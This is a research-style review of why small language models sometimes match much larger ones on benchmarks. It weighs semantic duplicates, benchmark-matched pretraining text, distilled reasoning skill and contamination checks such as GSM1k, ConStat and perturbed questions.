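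The researchers looked for such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They searched 1% of the initial training text and all the data from later stages, picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and had another language model judge whether they were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP question and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. None of the standard filters removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates or 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates.

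The figure for MBPP is more reliable than the one for CodeForces. About 40% of the closest matches the researchers sampled for MBPP were duplicates, which is unsurprising because any programming course might include such exercises. For CodeForces, the judge examined up to 500 passages per problem, so even a low error rate could give many problems a false match. A second model rechecked the matches to reduce this risk.

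To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and then tested it on all of them. On MuSR's murder mysteries, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. The model had not been trained on any version of the second half, so it could not have recalled those answers. Its accuracy on a different set of detective stories did not change, but it scored barely above chance on that set, so the result is weak evidence about whether the improvement carries over to other stories.

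The benefit varied with the task. Training on reworded logic puzzles from ZebraLogic hardly helped, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Training on new solutions to half the MBPP exercises raised accuracy by 8.7 points on that half and by 7.2 on the other. It also raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, so it improved a skill that was useful beyond MBPP.

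Part of these gains may have come from the reasoning in the training examples, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. A better teacher model produced larger gains. Training on passages that were similar in topic to the test, but not duplicates, did not help. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did get large gains from other questions of the same type, but their older models had little experience of the task, whereas Olmo 3 had already been trained to answer questions. Text on a similar topic also doesn't necessarily give a model practice at the same task.

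The researchers also tested a more realistic share of duplicates. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question, and trained three models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters on MuSR duplicates at that rate. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of this difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training. The test was only partly realistic, because MuSR had no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data, the models went through the examples ten times, and duplicates made up 5% of the material in total.

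The study did not compare small and large models, so it can't show whether semantic duplicates narrow the accuracy gap between them. It does show that a small model could gain 10 points on questions whose answers it hasn't memorised. A search for memorised answers would miss that gain, and so might a test on new questions written to the same pattern. The researchers recommend also reporting results on a related benchmark where the model scores well above chance.

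### Choosing training text to match benchmarks

Developers can also favour a benchmark by choosing ordinary web text that resembles its questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, did this openly. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks, including MMLU, and trained models on the top tenth. They trained more than 500 models to compare this method with other ways of selecting text.

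Models trained on the matched text reached the same average score with 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute than models trained on other carefully filtered text, and 4.7 times less than models trained on unfiltered text. Leaked test questions did not cause the improvement. Removing text that overlapped with the tests lowered the average score by only 0.2 points, and matching documents to the test questions instead of the practice questions made almost no difference.

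The benchmark used to choose training text had a large effect on what a model could do. Among models with 7 billion parameters, those trained on text chosen to match TriviaQA scored 48.8% on that benchmark, while those trained on text chosen to match HellaSwag scored 15.6% on it. Choosing text to match all ten benchmarks gave the best average on those ten, 66.5% compared with 64.8% for the usual filter. On 39 other benchmarks, the same model averaged 44.2%, compared with 46.3% for the usual filter. A small model trained on text chosen this way could therefore score as well as a larger one on the popular benchmarks but worse on others.

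The best degree of filtering depended on the amount of compute. Smaller models did best on the 3% of text that matched most closely, while the researchers projected that much larger ones would do best on the top 30%. Using the same strict filter for every size would therefore probably help the small models more and narrow the gap between small and large.

Well-chosen web text can make up for only a limited difference in size. If developers use about 20 training tokens per parameter, compute rises with the square of the number of parameters, so a 4.7-fold saving in compute lets a model match one about 2.2 times its size. On ARC's easier questions, where the saving was greatest at 10.4-fold, a model could match one about 3.2 times its size. The difference in size between VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 is far greater, so their tie must be explained by something with a much larger effect than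 well-chosen web text.

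## Reasoning skill that small models share with large ones

A small model can also match a large one because both have learned the same skill. After a model's initial training on text, developers often train it further to solve problems step by step. This can raise its scores on mathematics and programming far more than well-chosen web text does. The effect can be large. VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3 on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), while SmolLM3, another reasoning model with 3 billion parameters, scored 41.0 in the comparison by Xu and colleagues.

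### What each kind of training passes on

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Xu and colleagues rewrote existing questions with reliable answers into new questions, and had strong teacher models solve each one several times. They kept only the solutions with correct final answers, including the intermediate steps. They trained the small model on this material for five passes, then for two more on the hardest part, which consisted of long solutions to questions that an earlier model with 1.5 billion parameters had failed on at least six of eight attempts.

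The small model learns from these solutions how to break up a problem, try an approach and check the result. It does not learn facts that the teacher had no reason to write down, such as the year a university was founded when the problem is about geometry. It also does not automatically acquire all of the teacher's skill. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters on a 35-billion-parameter model's answers to almost 6,000 questions drawn from research papers. The smaller model's accuracy rose by only 2.8 points on newer research questions with a definite answer and by 10.6 points on judging whether mathematical claims were true, though some of the latter gain may have come from practice with true-or-false questions.

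Long training on selected data can also make up for a lack of parameters. Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, tested 72 small models and found that Qwen2.5 7B scored 91.8% on GSM8K, while Mistral 7B scored 54.8%. They attribute the difference mainly to Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens of training text and its later training. Leaked questions might have contributed, but Qwen2.5 had almost as large a lead, 57.7% to 23.1%, at sorting lists of random numbers, which neither model could have memorised because the researchers had generated them.

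More text helps some skills more than others. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) calls a skill "data-hungry" if, for a fixed amount of compute, the best model for it has fewer parameters and more training text than the best all-round model. For a "capacity-hungry" skill, the best model has more parameters and less training text. A small model trained for a long time should come closest to a large one on data-hungry skills.

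Reinforcement learning on checkable problems gives the model much less information than distillation does, because a program only checks each final answer or runs the code. Xu and colleagues gave the most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time:

*w* = e^(−*γD*)

Here *D* measures how far the model's success rate on a problem is from 50%, and *γ* sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. Before each stage, the researchers removed problems that the model always or never solved, because the method works by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. This kind of training makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve sometimes. It is a poor way to teach facts, because marking an answer wrong does not reveal the right one. It can still reinforce a memorised answer if the practice problems include a test question.

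Writing out its reasoning helps a model during a test. The model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer answer gives it more computation, and it can refer back to what it has already written. This is useful for calculations with many steps. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) found much smaller benefits for text classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Step-by-step reasoning typically improved large models' results by 1 to 3%, and more elaborate methods sometimes worsened small models' results.

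Extra computation also helped VibeThinker-3B more with mathematics than with knowledge. In one test, the model made 32 attempts at each problem, checked five important claims in each attempt, and gave more weight to answers whose claims passed the checks. This removed 62% of its errors on the 2025 AIME and 18% on IMO-AnswerBench. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require more factual knowledge, it removed only 9%.

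### One family, two sizes

Comparing two models from the same developer separates reasoning from stored facts more clearly. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together in August 2025, after training both with similar reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming problems. Both use a mixture of experts. The larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters (116.8 billion against 20.9 billion) but only 1.4 times as many active for each token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion), so it has much more room for facts but does only slightly more computation per token.

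OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives these scores, in percent, without web search or other tools:

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 91.7 | 92.5 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5 | 80.1 | 8.6 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 6.7 | 16.8 | 10.1 |
| PersonQA, facts about people | 15.5 | 29.8 | 14.3 |

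The models scored almost the same on the mathematics exam, but the larger one answered 2.5 times as many SimpleQA questions correctly. The smaller model attempted 98% of the SimpleQA questions and the larger one attempted 95%, so declining to answer does not explain the smaller model's lower score. Two models with very different amounts of stored knowledge can therefore get nearly the same score on a reasoning test.

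This does not rule out that one or both models had seen the exam, because even a small model can memorise 30 answers if they appear often enough. But OpenAI gives June 2024 as the models' knowledge cutoff, and the exam took place in February 2025. Any leak probably came from the later training on problems, whose sources the model card does not list.

The effect of reasoning length is also hard to explain by recall alone. These models can be set to low, medium or high reasoning effort, and higher settings produce longer reasoning. On AIME 2025, the smaller model's score rose from 37.1% at low effort to 91.7% at high effort, and the larger model's rose from 50.4% to 92.5%. A model that had memorised the final answers should need little reasoning to give them. Longer reasoning might help a model reconstruct a partly memorised solution, but it is more obviously useful for working one out.

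Longer reasoning also narrowed the size gap on the mathematics exams more than on the tests that depend on knowledge:

| Benchmark | Gap at low effort | Gap at medium effort | Gap at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.2 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 10.3 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| MMLU | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

The gap on AIME narrows partly because both models get most of the problems right at high effort, which leaves little room for a difference. Results on 30 problems can also vary a lot, as the irregular figures for 2024 show. If each 2025 score came from a single attempt, the interval for the gap would run from about −13 to 14 points, so the exam alone cannot show that the two models reason equally well.

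Results from other contests suggest that they do not. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran both models themselves, four times on each problem, and found the same 0.8-point gap on AIME 2025. But the larger model led by 6.7 points on a contest from Brown University, 13.1 on one from Carnegie Mellon, and 15.0 on the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), where it scored 90.0% and the smaller model 75.0%.

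These gaps are easier to compare on the ability scale from item response theory. If every question in a test has the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the difference in ability between a large model with accuracy *L* and a small one with accuracy *S* is:

ln(*L* ÷ (1 − *L*)) − ln(*S* ÷ (1 − *S*))

The difference between the two models is about 0.1 on AIME 2025, 1.0 on SimpleQA and 1.1 on HMMT. By this rough measure, the larger model's advantage in hard mathematics is about as large as its advantage in factual recall. The near-tie on AIME is still a good example of two models scoring about the same despite unequal factual recall, but it overstates how much reasoning skill they share.

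### How the gap varies by task

Small models have improved much faster at reasoning than at remembering facts. Li compared 100 open models released at different times, using questions about obscure facts. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by only 0.13 points per month of later release, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If factual recall had improved at the rate other researchers estimated for general benchmarks, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

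Li's choice of questions may exaggerate the effect of size, because he dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not. This choice is less likely to explain why newer models did no better than older ones of the same size.

VibeThinker-3B's results partly follow this pattern. It trailed DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.9 points on HMMT and by 0.6 on a recent version of LiveCodeBench, but by 12.2 on GPQA-Diamond. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), which describes the earlier 1.5-billion-parameter version, reports that this version trailed the leading models by 20 to 40 points on GPQA.

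Another result fits less well with Xu and colleagues' view that reasoning needs few parameters. On OJBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, VibeThinker-3B scored 38.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 48.4. The 9.8-point gap is nearly as wide as the one on GPQA-Diamond, even though OJBench problems mainly require reasoning and a computer can check the answers.

Good training can give a small model considerable reasoning skill, but tests by Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a model can still be too small for a task that requires no outside knowledge. The 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 were 7.0 points apart on GSM8K but 17.8 points apart at sorting random numbers. Removing many of Llama 3.1 8B's parameters reduced its accuracy from 83.5% to 51.9% on GSM8K and from 60.1% to 15.9% at sorting.

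The size gap also varies widely between academic subjects. Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, compared two pairs of models from the same families, running each model ten times on every question. The larger models' average leads, in percentage points, were:

| Subject | Qwen3, 8 billion and 32 billion | gpt-oss, 20b and 120b |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| Physics | 7.4 | 1.8 |
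| Chemistry | 11.0 | 17.4 |
| Programming | 3.3 | 1.3 |

Chemistry had the widest gap in both families, perhaps because its questions often combine reasoning with specialised facts. The Qwen3 figure for physics is unreliable because scores on one of the three physics benchmarks varied enormously. Gaps also differ within a subject, which the averages don't show. The larger gpt-oss model led by 0.8 points on the mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, but by 12.0 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. A near-tie on one mathematics benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the models will score similarly on another.

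### Questions that only the larger model solves

An average gap does not show what the larger model does better, so Lin and Huang developed a method to isolate the questions on which its advantage is most reliable. They kept a question only if the larger model's success rate over ten attempts was at least 60 percentage points higher than the smaller model's. For example, a question would qualify if the larger model succeeded nine times and the smaller one no more than three times.

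This rule excludes most differences due to luck. If two models each had a 50% chance of solving a question on each attempt, the probability that a given one would solve it at least six more times than the other is only about 0.6%. Of roughly 2,900 questions, 115 met the rule for Qwen3 and 106 for gpt-oss. Even if both models had a 50% chance on every question, luck would have produced only about 17.

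Lin and Huang then gave another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, pairs of solutions to these questions, each pairing a correct one from the larger model with an incorrect one from the smaller. Gemini listed the reasons why the larger model had succeeded. After removing near-duplicates, Lin and Huang had 1,824 reasons for Qwen3 and 1,963 for gpt-oss, and they sorted each family's reasons into six groups by similarity of meaning.

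The most common theme was "constraint-guided reasoning". The larger models tended to work out what conditions an answer had to satisfy, restate the problem in terms of those conditions, and use them to rule out possibilities and check intermediate steps. The smaller models more often tried one possibility after another. One of the groups for gpt-oss involved finding repeating patterns in remainders. For example, the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, so a model can find the last digit of 7^2026 by dividing 2,026 by 4. The remainder is 2, so the last digit is the second in the pattern, 9. In programming, the larger models were better at tracking how a program's values changed after each step.

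The smaller models usually read the questions correctly. Their first mistakes mostly came when they translated a problem into mathematics or logic, or when they carried out the steps. Repeated attempts at the same question tended to go wrong at the same stage, which suggests a consistent weakness.

However, the method may overstate the role of reasoning. Lin and Huang told Gemini which solution was correct and asked it to "generalize to universal reasoning skills". If the smaller model had failed because it did not know a chemical property, Gemini would have had to describe that missing fact as a missing skill. Lin and Huang also did not apply the method to questions that only the smaller model solved, which would have shown whether Gemini gives the same descriptions whenever it compares a correct solution with a wrong one.

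The method does not rule out memorisation either. Larger models remember more of their training data, so they may have memorised the solutions to some of the questions that only they solve. A memorised solution could look like well-organised reasoning, particularly if a skilled person wrote the original. The explanation would be more convincing if the larger models kept their advantage on new questions with the same structure.

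### Whether the teaching material contained the test

The most serious objection to the skill-based explanation is that distillation can leak test questions into the small model's training data. A developer that collects thousands of competition problems may include some test questions. Rewriting the problems can make those questions harder to recognise, but training on them can still help the model on the test. A teacher model that has memorised a solution can also pass it on as a worked example. The small model would then appear to have learned to reason when part of its score came from training on the answers.

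VibeThinker-3B could have memorised test questions during training. Xu and colleagues removed training examples that shared strings of words with the test sets, but Yang and colleagues showed that paraphrased test questions can pass such a filter. A leaked question could have had a strong effect because it would have appeared many times, late in training. If the researchers had kept four solutions to a question, the model would have seen it 20 times in the first stage of distillation, and another 8 times if it was hard enough for the second. In the experiments with planted multiple-choice questions, 12 copies raised a very small model's score by almost 15 points.

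The best evidence against a leak is good performance on questions written after the training data was complete. Xu and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B on 32 programming problems from LeetCode contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. The model attempted each problem four times and passed on 123 of 128 attempts (96.1%). Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, passed on 116. A model that had depended on leaked solutions should have done much worse.

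The test leaves some doubt, because the researchers do not say when they finished collecting training data, and they published their results about two weeks after the last contest. The problems were also easy for the strongest models, one of which passed every time. Success at programming also cannot show that the mathematics scores were unaffected by leaked problems. The 2026 AIME took place about four months before the model's release, so its problems could have entered the training data.

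A better test would be to run the small and large models under the same conditions on mathematics contests held after their release. Balunović and colleagues tested models on new contests and found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, which makes the gpt-oss scores on that exam harder to trust. In later work on questions from new research papers, Dekoninck and colleagues found that models almost always did about as well on questions published after their release as on earlier ones. This shows that models can score highly in mathematics without leaked questions, but it does not rule out leaks for any particular small model.

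If the developers released the distilled training data, other researchers could search it for the test questions, including reworded and translated versions. They could then remove any they found, repeat the training and compare the scores. A large drop on the original test, with little change on new contests, would suggest that leaked questions had raised the original score. If the score stayed the same, the small model's result probably came from the rest of its training.

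## Comparing both models on new and altered questions

A leaked question raises a model's score on that question and, in most of the planted experiments, on few others. The most informative control is therefore to test the small and the large model on the original benchmark and then on matched new questions, which have the same style and difficulty but which neither model could have seen. Each model's drop is its accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the new ones. The difference between drops is:

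(small model's original score − its new score) − (large model's original score − its new score)

Suppose a small model's accuracy falls from 88% on the original questions to 70% on the new or altered ones, while a large model's falls from 89% to 86%. The small model drops 15 points more than the large one (18 versus 3). The gap between them widens from 1 point to 16, so they are nearly tied only on the original questions. With 500 questions in each set, the difference in drops is somewhere between about 9 and 21 points after allowing for sampling error.

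A larger drop in the small model does not by itself show that it memorised more, because a model's drop depends on how much it could gain from a leak as well as on how much it recalled. If the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones, the new score can be used as *U*, the score without a leak, in the earlier formula. In the example, the share of answers recalled, *r*, is then 60% for the small model and 21% for the large one. In the earlier case, where both models recall 90% of the answers and score 96% and 98%, the small model would fall by 36 points on new questions and the large one by 18.

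### Four possible results

| Small model | Large model | Most direct reading | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Both relied on having seen the original questions | The new questions are harder |
| Holds | Holds | The tie carries over to new questions | The new questions are so similar that stored answers still help, or so easy that both models are at the ceiling |
| Falls | Holds | The small model relied more on the original questions | The original questions were too easy to show the large model's lead |
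| Holds | Falls | The large model relied more on the original questions | The change causes a problem specific to the large model, such as answers that exceed the length limit |

If both models memorised the test, both should be less accurate on new or altered questions. If the large model is also more capable, the small model's accuracy should fall further, and the usual gap between them should return.

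If neither model's accuracy falls on the new and altered questions, memorised answers are unlikely to explain their similar benchmark scores. The small model may still have had more practice with that type of question, and train-before-test is a better check for that.

If only the large model's accuracy falls on the new or altered questions, memorisation could be the cause, because larger models usually recall more of the same training data. The large model may have matched a better-trained small model on the original benchmark only because it had memorised leaked questions.

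### When the new questions are harder

Equal drops may mean only that the new questions are harder. Harder questions can also cause unequal drops if the original scores were near the ceiling. The two models from the item response example, with abilities of 3 and 4, score 95.3% and 98.2% on questions of difficulty 0, but 73.1% and 88.1% on questions of difficulty 2. The weaker model's score drops by about 12 points more, although neither model has memorised anything.

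Harder questions are a poor explanation for the invented result above. If the new questions were hard enough to lower the small model's score from 88% to 70%, the same formula predicts that the large model's score would fall from 89% to about 72%, rather than to the 86% it received.

Researchers can check whether the original and new questions are equally difficult by having people attempt both sets, or by testing models that could not have been trained on either. "A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" reports both checks for GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K.

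### GSM1k

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, the researchers hired people to write the problems without help from language models. They showed each writer three GSM8K problems and asked for new ones that needed a given number of steps. A second group solved the problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. They then kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

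When shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, which suggests that GSM1k was no harder.

The test with unexposed models was less useful. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on text that predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. But the largest GPT-2 solved less than 1% of each set, so its scores could hardly have differed.

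The tests covered models from 2024 and earlier. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The leading developers may have been more careful to keep benchmark questions from leaking into their training data, or their models may have been good enough to solve the new problems despite any leaks. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have protected only that model from leaks.

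The study includes a near-tie between models of very different sizes. Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters and scored 56.6% on GSM8K, while Llama 2 70B scored 55.2%. On GSM1k, Phi-2 fell to 50.4% and Llama 2 only to 54.4%. The researchers also ran every model with a second prompt, which used different worked examples. The table gives drops in percentage points for this pair and four others:

| Small and large model | Small model's drop | Large model's drop | Difference between drops | Difference with the second prompt |
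|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B | 6.3 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B and 70B | 6.2 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Yi Chat, 6B and 34B | 8.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Gemma, 2B and 7B | 1.5 | 4.3 | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| Phi-3 128k, mini and medium | 1.1 | 4.4 | −3.3 | 4.0 |

The small model's accuracy fell more than the large model's in three pairs and less in one, while the result for Phi-3 depended on the prompt. Even with more than 1,200 questions in each set, the 95% interval for Phi-2 and Llama 2 runs from about 0 to 11 points. If the two sets were equally hard, Phi-2's drop corresponds to recalling about 13% of the answers, so most of its score came from something other than recall.

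The first version of *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* used 1,250 problems and reported a largest drop of 13 points, compared with 8 points in the current version. Between versions, the researchers raised the token limit from the default of 256 to 1,000 because the lower limit had cut off some models before they finished reasoning. They also removed some problems. The first version reported a drop of almost 10 points for Phi-3, but in the current version no Phi-3 model drops by more than 4.4 points with the standard prompt. Part of the apparent overfitting therefore probably came from the test settings.

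A drop also doesn't show how a score became inflated. A mathematics model had one of the largest drops, 7.2 points, but it assigned the GSM8K test text a fairly low probability, which suggests that it had not seen the questions. The researchers suspect that a second model, which scored the first model's reasoning steps during training, had passed on information about the solutions.

GSM1k is now less useful for testing new models. The researchers kept the problems private at first but promised to publish them by June 2025, so later models may have trained on them.

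### Correcting for difficulty with ConStat

Writing new questions that are exactly as hard as the old ones is difficult, and Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, avoid the need for it. They treat any benchmark score that is too high, relative to other models, to carry over to similar questions as contaminated, whatever the cause. Their method has five steps:

1. Test a set of reference models on the original benchmark and on a comparison benchmark. The researchers used 20 models, plus an imaginary one that guesses at random.
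2. Fit a curve that converts a score on the comparison benchmark into the score a typical model gets on the original.
3. Test the suspect model on the comparison benchmark, and use the curve to find its expected score on the original.
4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one.
5. Repeat the calculation with random resamples of the reference models and questions to get an interval.

If *H* is the curve, then:

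inflation = original score − *H*(comparison score)

In the researchers' illustration, a model scores 72% on the original benchmark and 60% on the comparison benchmark, a drop of 12 points. But typical models that score 60% on the comparison benchmark score only 37% on the original, so the model's original score is inflated by 35 points. The 12-point drop understates the inflation because the comparison questions were easier.

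When a small and a large model tie on a benchmark, a researcher can subtract the large model's inflation from the small model's. This also deals with the ceiling problem, because the method doesn't assume that the curve is a straight line.

The comparison benchmark can contain reworded versions of the original questions, new questions of the same kind, or a different test of the same skill. Dekoninck and colleagues checked the method on 61 models that they deliberately trained on benchmark questions or rewordings of them. It detected 98% of these models when the comparison used new questions, and 89% of those trained on the original wording when it used reworded questions. They trained each model on only half of a benchmark, so they could measure the true inflation of its score by comparing the two halves. The method's estimates followed the true inflation closely.

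Among the published models tested, inflation had no simple relationship with model size. Across six Qwen 1.5 models with 1.8 billion to 110 billion parameters, testing with new questions revealed inflation only in the 4-billion model, by 5.4 points on GSM8K. In the Yi family, the 34-billion model had inflation of about 6 points on two benchmarks, while the 6-billion model had no significant inflation.

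If the reference models were also trained on the benchmark, ConStat measures only how much more the suspect model gained from it than they did. The comparison benchmark also has to allow the same kind of answer. Using MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, as the comparison, ConStat estimated that Phi-2's GSM8K score was inflated by 39 points. But models could write out their reasoning on GSM8K, while on MathQA they had to choose an option immediately. The researchers suspect that this difference explains much of the estimated inflation.

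### Problems joined in pairs

Another way to make new questions is to combine old ones. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, joined GSM8K problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. The second problem therefore had a new answer. If a model solves a share *S*₁ of the first problems and *S*₂ of the second ones when they appear alone, it should solve this share of the pairs:

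*S*₁ × *S*₂

Two models that both solve 90% of each set should therefore solve 81% of the pairs. If, in an invented example, the small model solves 65% of the pairs and the large one 79%, they fall short by 16 and 2 points respectively, a difference in skill that was not visible in their equal scores on single problems.

Hosseini and colleagues tested 1,200 pairs and found this pattern in four model families, each with a cheaper and a more expensive version. The cheaper models did about as well or slightly worse on ordinary GSM8K, but their shortfall on the pairs was 2 to 12 times as large. GPT-4o mini nearly matched GPT-4o on single problems but fell much further behind on pairs. The researchers used parameter count or price to decide which model was cheaper, so when model sizes are undisclosed, this is only a rough comparison of small and large models.

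The larger shortfall in small models is not good evidence that they had memorised GSM8K. Most models did about as well on the second problems, whose numbers had been changed, as on the originals. They could not have done so by repeating stored answers. Hosseini and colleagues instead found that some models overlooked details when the prompt contained two problems, and that many made mistakes on the second problem after solving the first.

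Too much training on one style of problem can cause a similar shortfall. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K's practice problems, its accuracy on pairs rose for the first 100 steps. By 400 steps it had fallen, although accuracy on single problems was still rising.

Larger models do not always combine steps better. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often models failed a two-step task after succeeding at each step separately. The failure rate was no lower for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model than for the 70-billion-parameter one. Reasoning training made more difference, with a rate of 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same developer. A small reasoning model could therefore do better on paired problems than a larger model without reasoning training, so the two models being compared should have had the same kind of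 training.

### What different alterations test

Altering existing questions is cheaper than writing new ones, but each kind of alteration blocks only some forms of recall:

| Alteration | What a model can still reuse | Why accuracy may fall without memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The stored answer, if it recognises the question | The new wording may be less clear |
| New numbers | The stored method | The arithmetic may be harder |
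| Changed logic | General skills and facts | The new solution is usually harder |
| Correct option replaced by "None of the other answers" | Stored knowledge that the other options are wrong | The model has to reject every other option, and may have learned to avoid this one |

Rewording questions is a good test of whether a model has memorised their exact text. In the planted experiments with MATH, rewording alone reduced accuracy almost to zero. A more capable model may still recognise a reworded question, so it can keep its score even if it has memorised the answer.

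Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used GPT-4o to reword 100 MMLU questions and tested six models on both versions. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points on the reworded questions. GPT-4o mini fell from 52.9% to 46.9%, while GPT-4o rose from 58.8% to 67.7%, a difference of 14.9 points between the two changes. This could reflect memorisation by the smaller model, but GPT-4o may also have found the questions easier because it had reworded them itself. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on the 14.9-point difference is about 19 points either way if we treat the scores as independent.

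The researchers also rewrote the questions to describe people and things indirectly instead of naming them. This lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 3.9 points but hardly changed GPT-4o's. Some other results look unreliable. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored only 29.2% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A fault in collecting or marking its answers is a more likely explanation than a lack of knowledge.

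### New numbers

GSM-Symbolic is the best-known test that changes the numbers in benchmark questions. In 2024, researchers at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and created 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models, reported that accuracy consistently fell, and argued that the models were not really reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models. Fifty versions of one problem provide much less information than 50 separate problems, so the researchers used a statistical model that allows each template its own difficulty. In this analysis, accuracy changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. After the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant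 for four of the eight.

Długosz and colleagues then changed the worked examples in the prompt, for instance by rewording the solutions or writing them as computer code. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of the four new prompts. Reliance on learned patterns was the only explanation they could find for the drops in two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. Phi-2 seemed to have trouble with arithmetic, since its drop disappeared when it could write code to do the calculation. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether larger models would have had smaller drops.

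The Apple researchers also added irrelevant details to the problems, which had a much larger effect: GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. A re-test in March 2026 used GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The original altered problems were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 problems. Accuracy again fell sharply, but many of the details could reasonably have affected the answer, such as last month's price given alongside the current one. On the 117 problems where another model judged the added detail clearly irrelevant, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, which was not significant. The large drop came mostly from ambiguous questions, and neither Claude model showed a reliable drop on the clear ones.

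### Changed logic

Changing a problem's logic tests whether a model has memorised a method. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students rewrite 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. The simple version of each problem had a new answer but the same method. The hard version looked almost the same as the original but needed a different method.

One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in a set order, and the first and third must each sit next to the second. The answer is then 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

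The results include another near-tie between a small model and one that is probably much larger, although OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4 Turbo's size:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% |

The small model's accuracy fell by 5.4 points more than the large model's on the simple version and by 9.0 points more on the hard one. The small model may have relied more on familiar problems. But with only 279 problems, neither difference is clearly larger than sampling error unless a question-by-question comparison gives a narrower confidence interval.

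Every model did worse on the hard version, partly because it is more difficult, according to Huang and colleagues. They compared the models' wrong answers with correct solutions to the easier versions, and estimated from 20 mistakes per model that misapplied memorised methods caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The rest had other causes, such as faulty calculation.

The study also gives an example of heavy recall. Its problems came from MATH's practice set, which developers often use for training, and from MATH's test set. MetaMath, a model with 13 billion parameters, solved 32.3% of the original practice problems but 5.2% of the original test problems. On the simple versions, where the answers had changed, it solved 7.3% of the practice problems and 7.8% of the test problems, so its advantage on the practice set disappeared.

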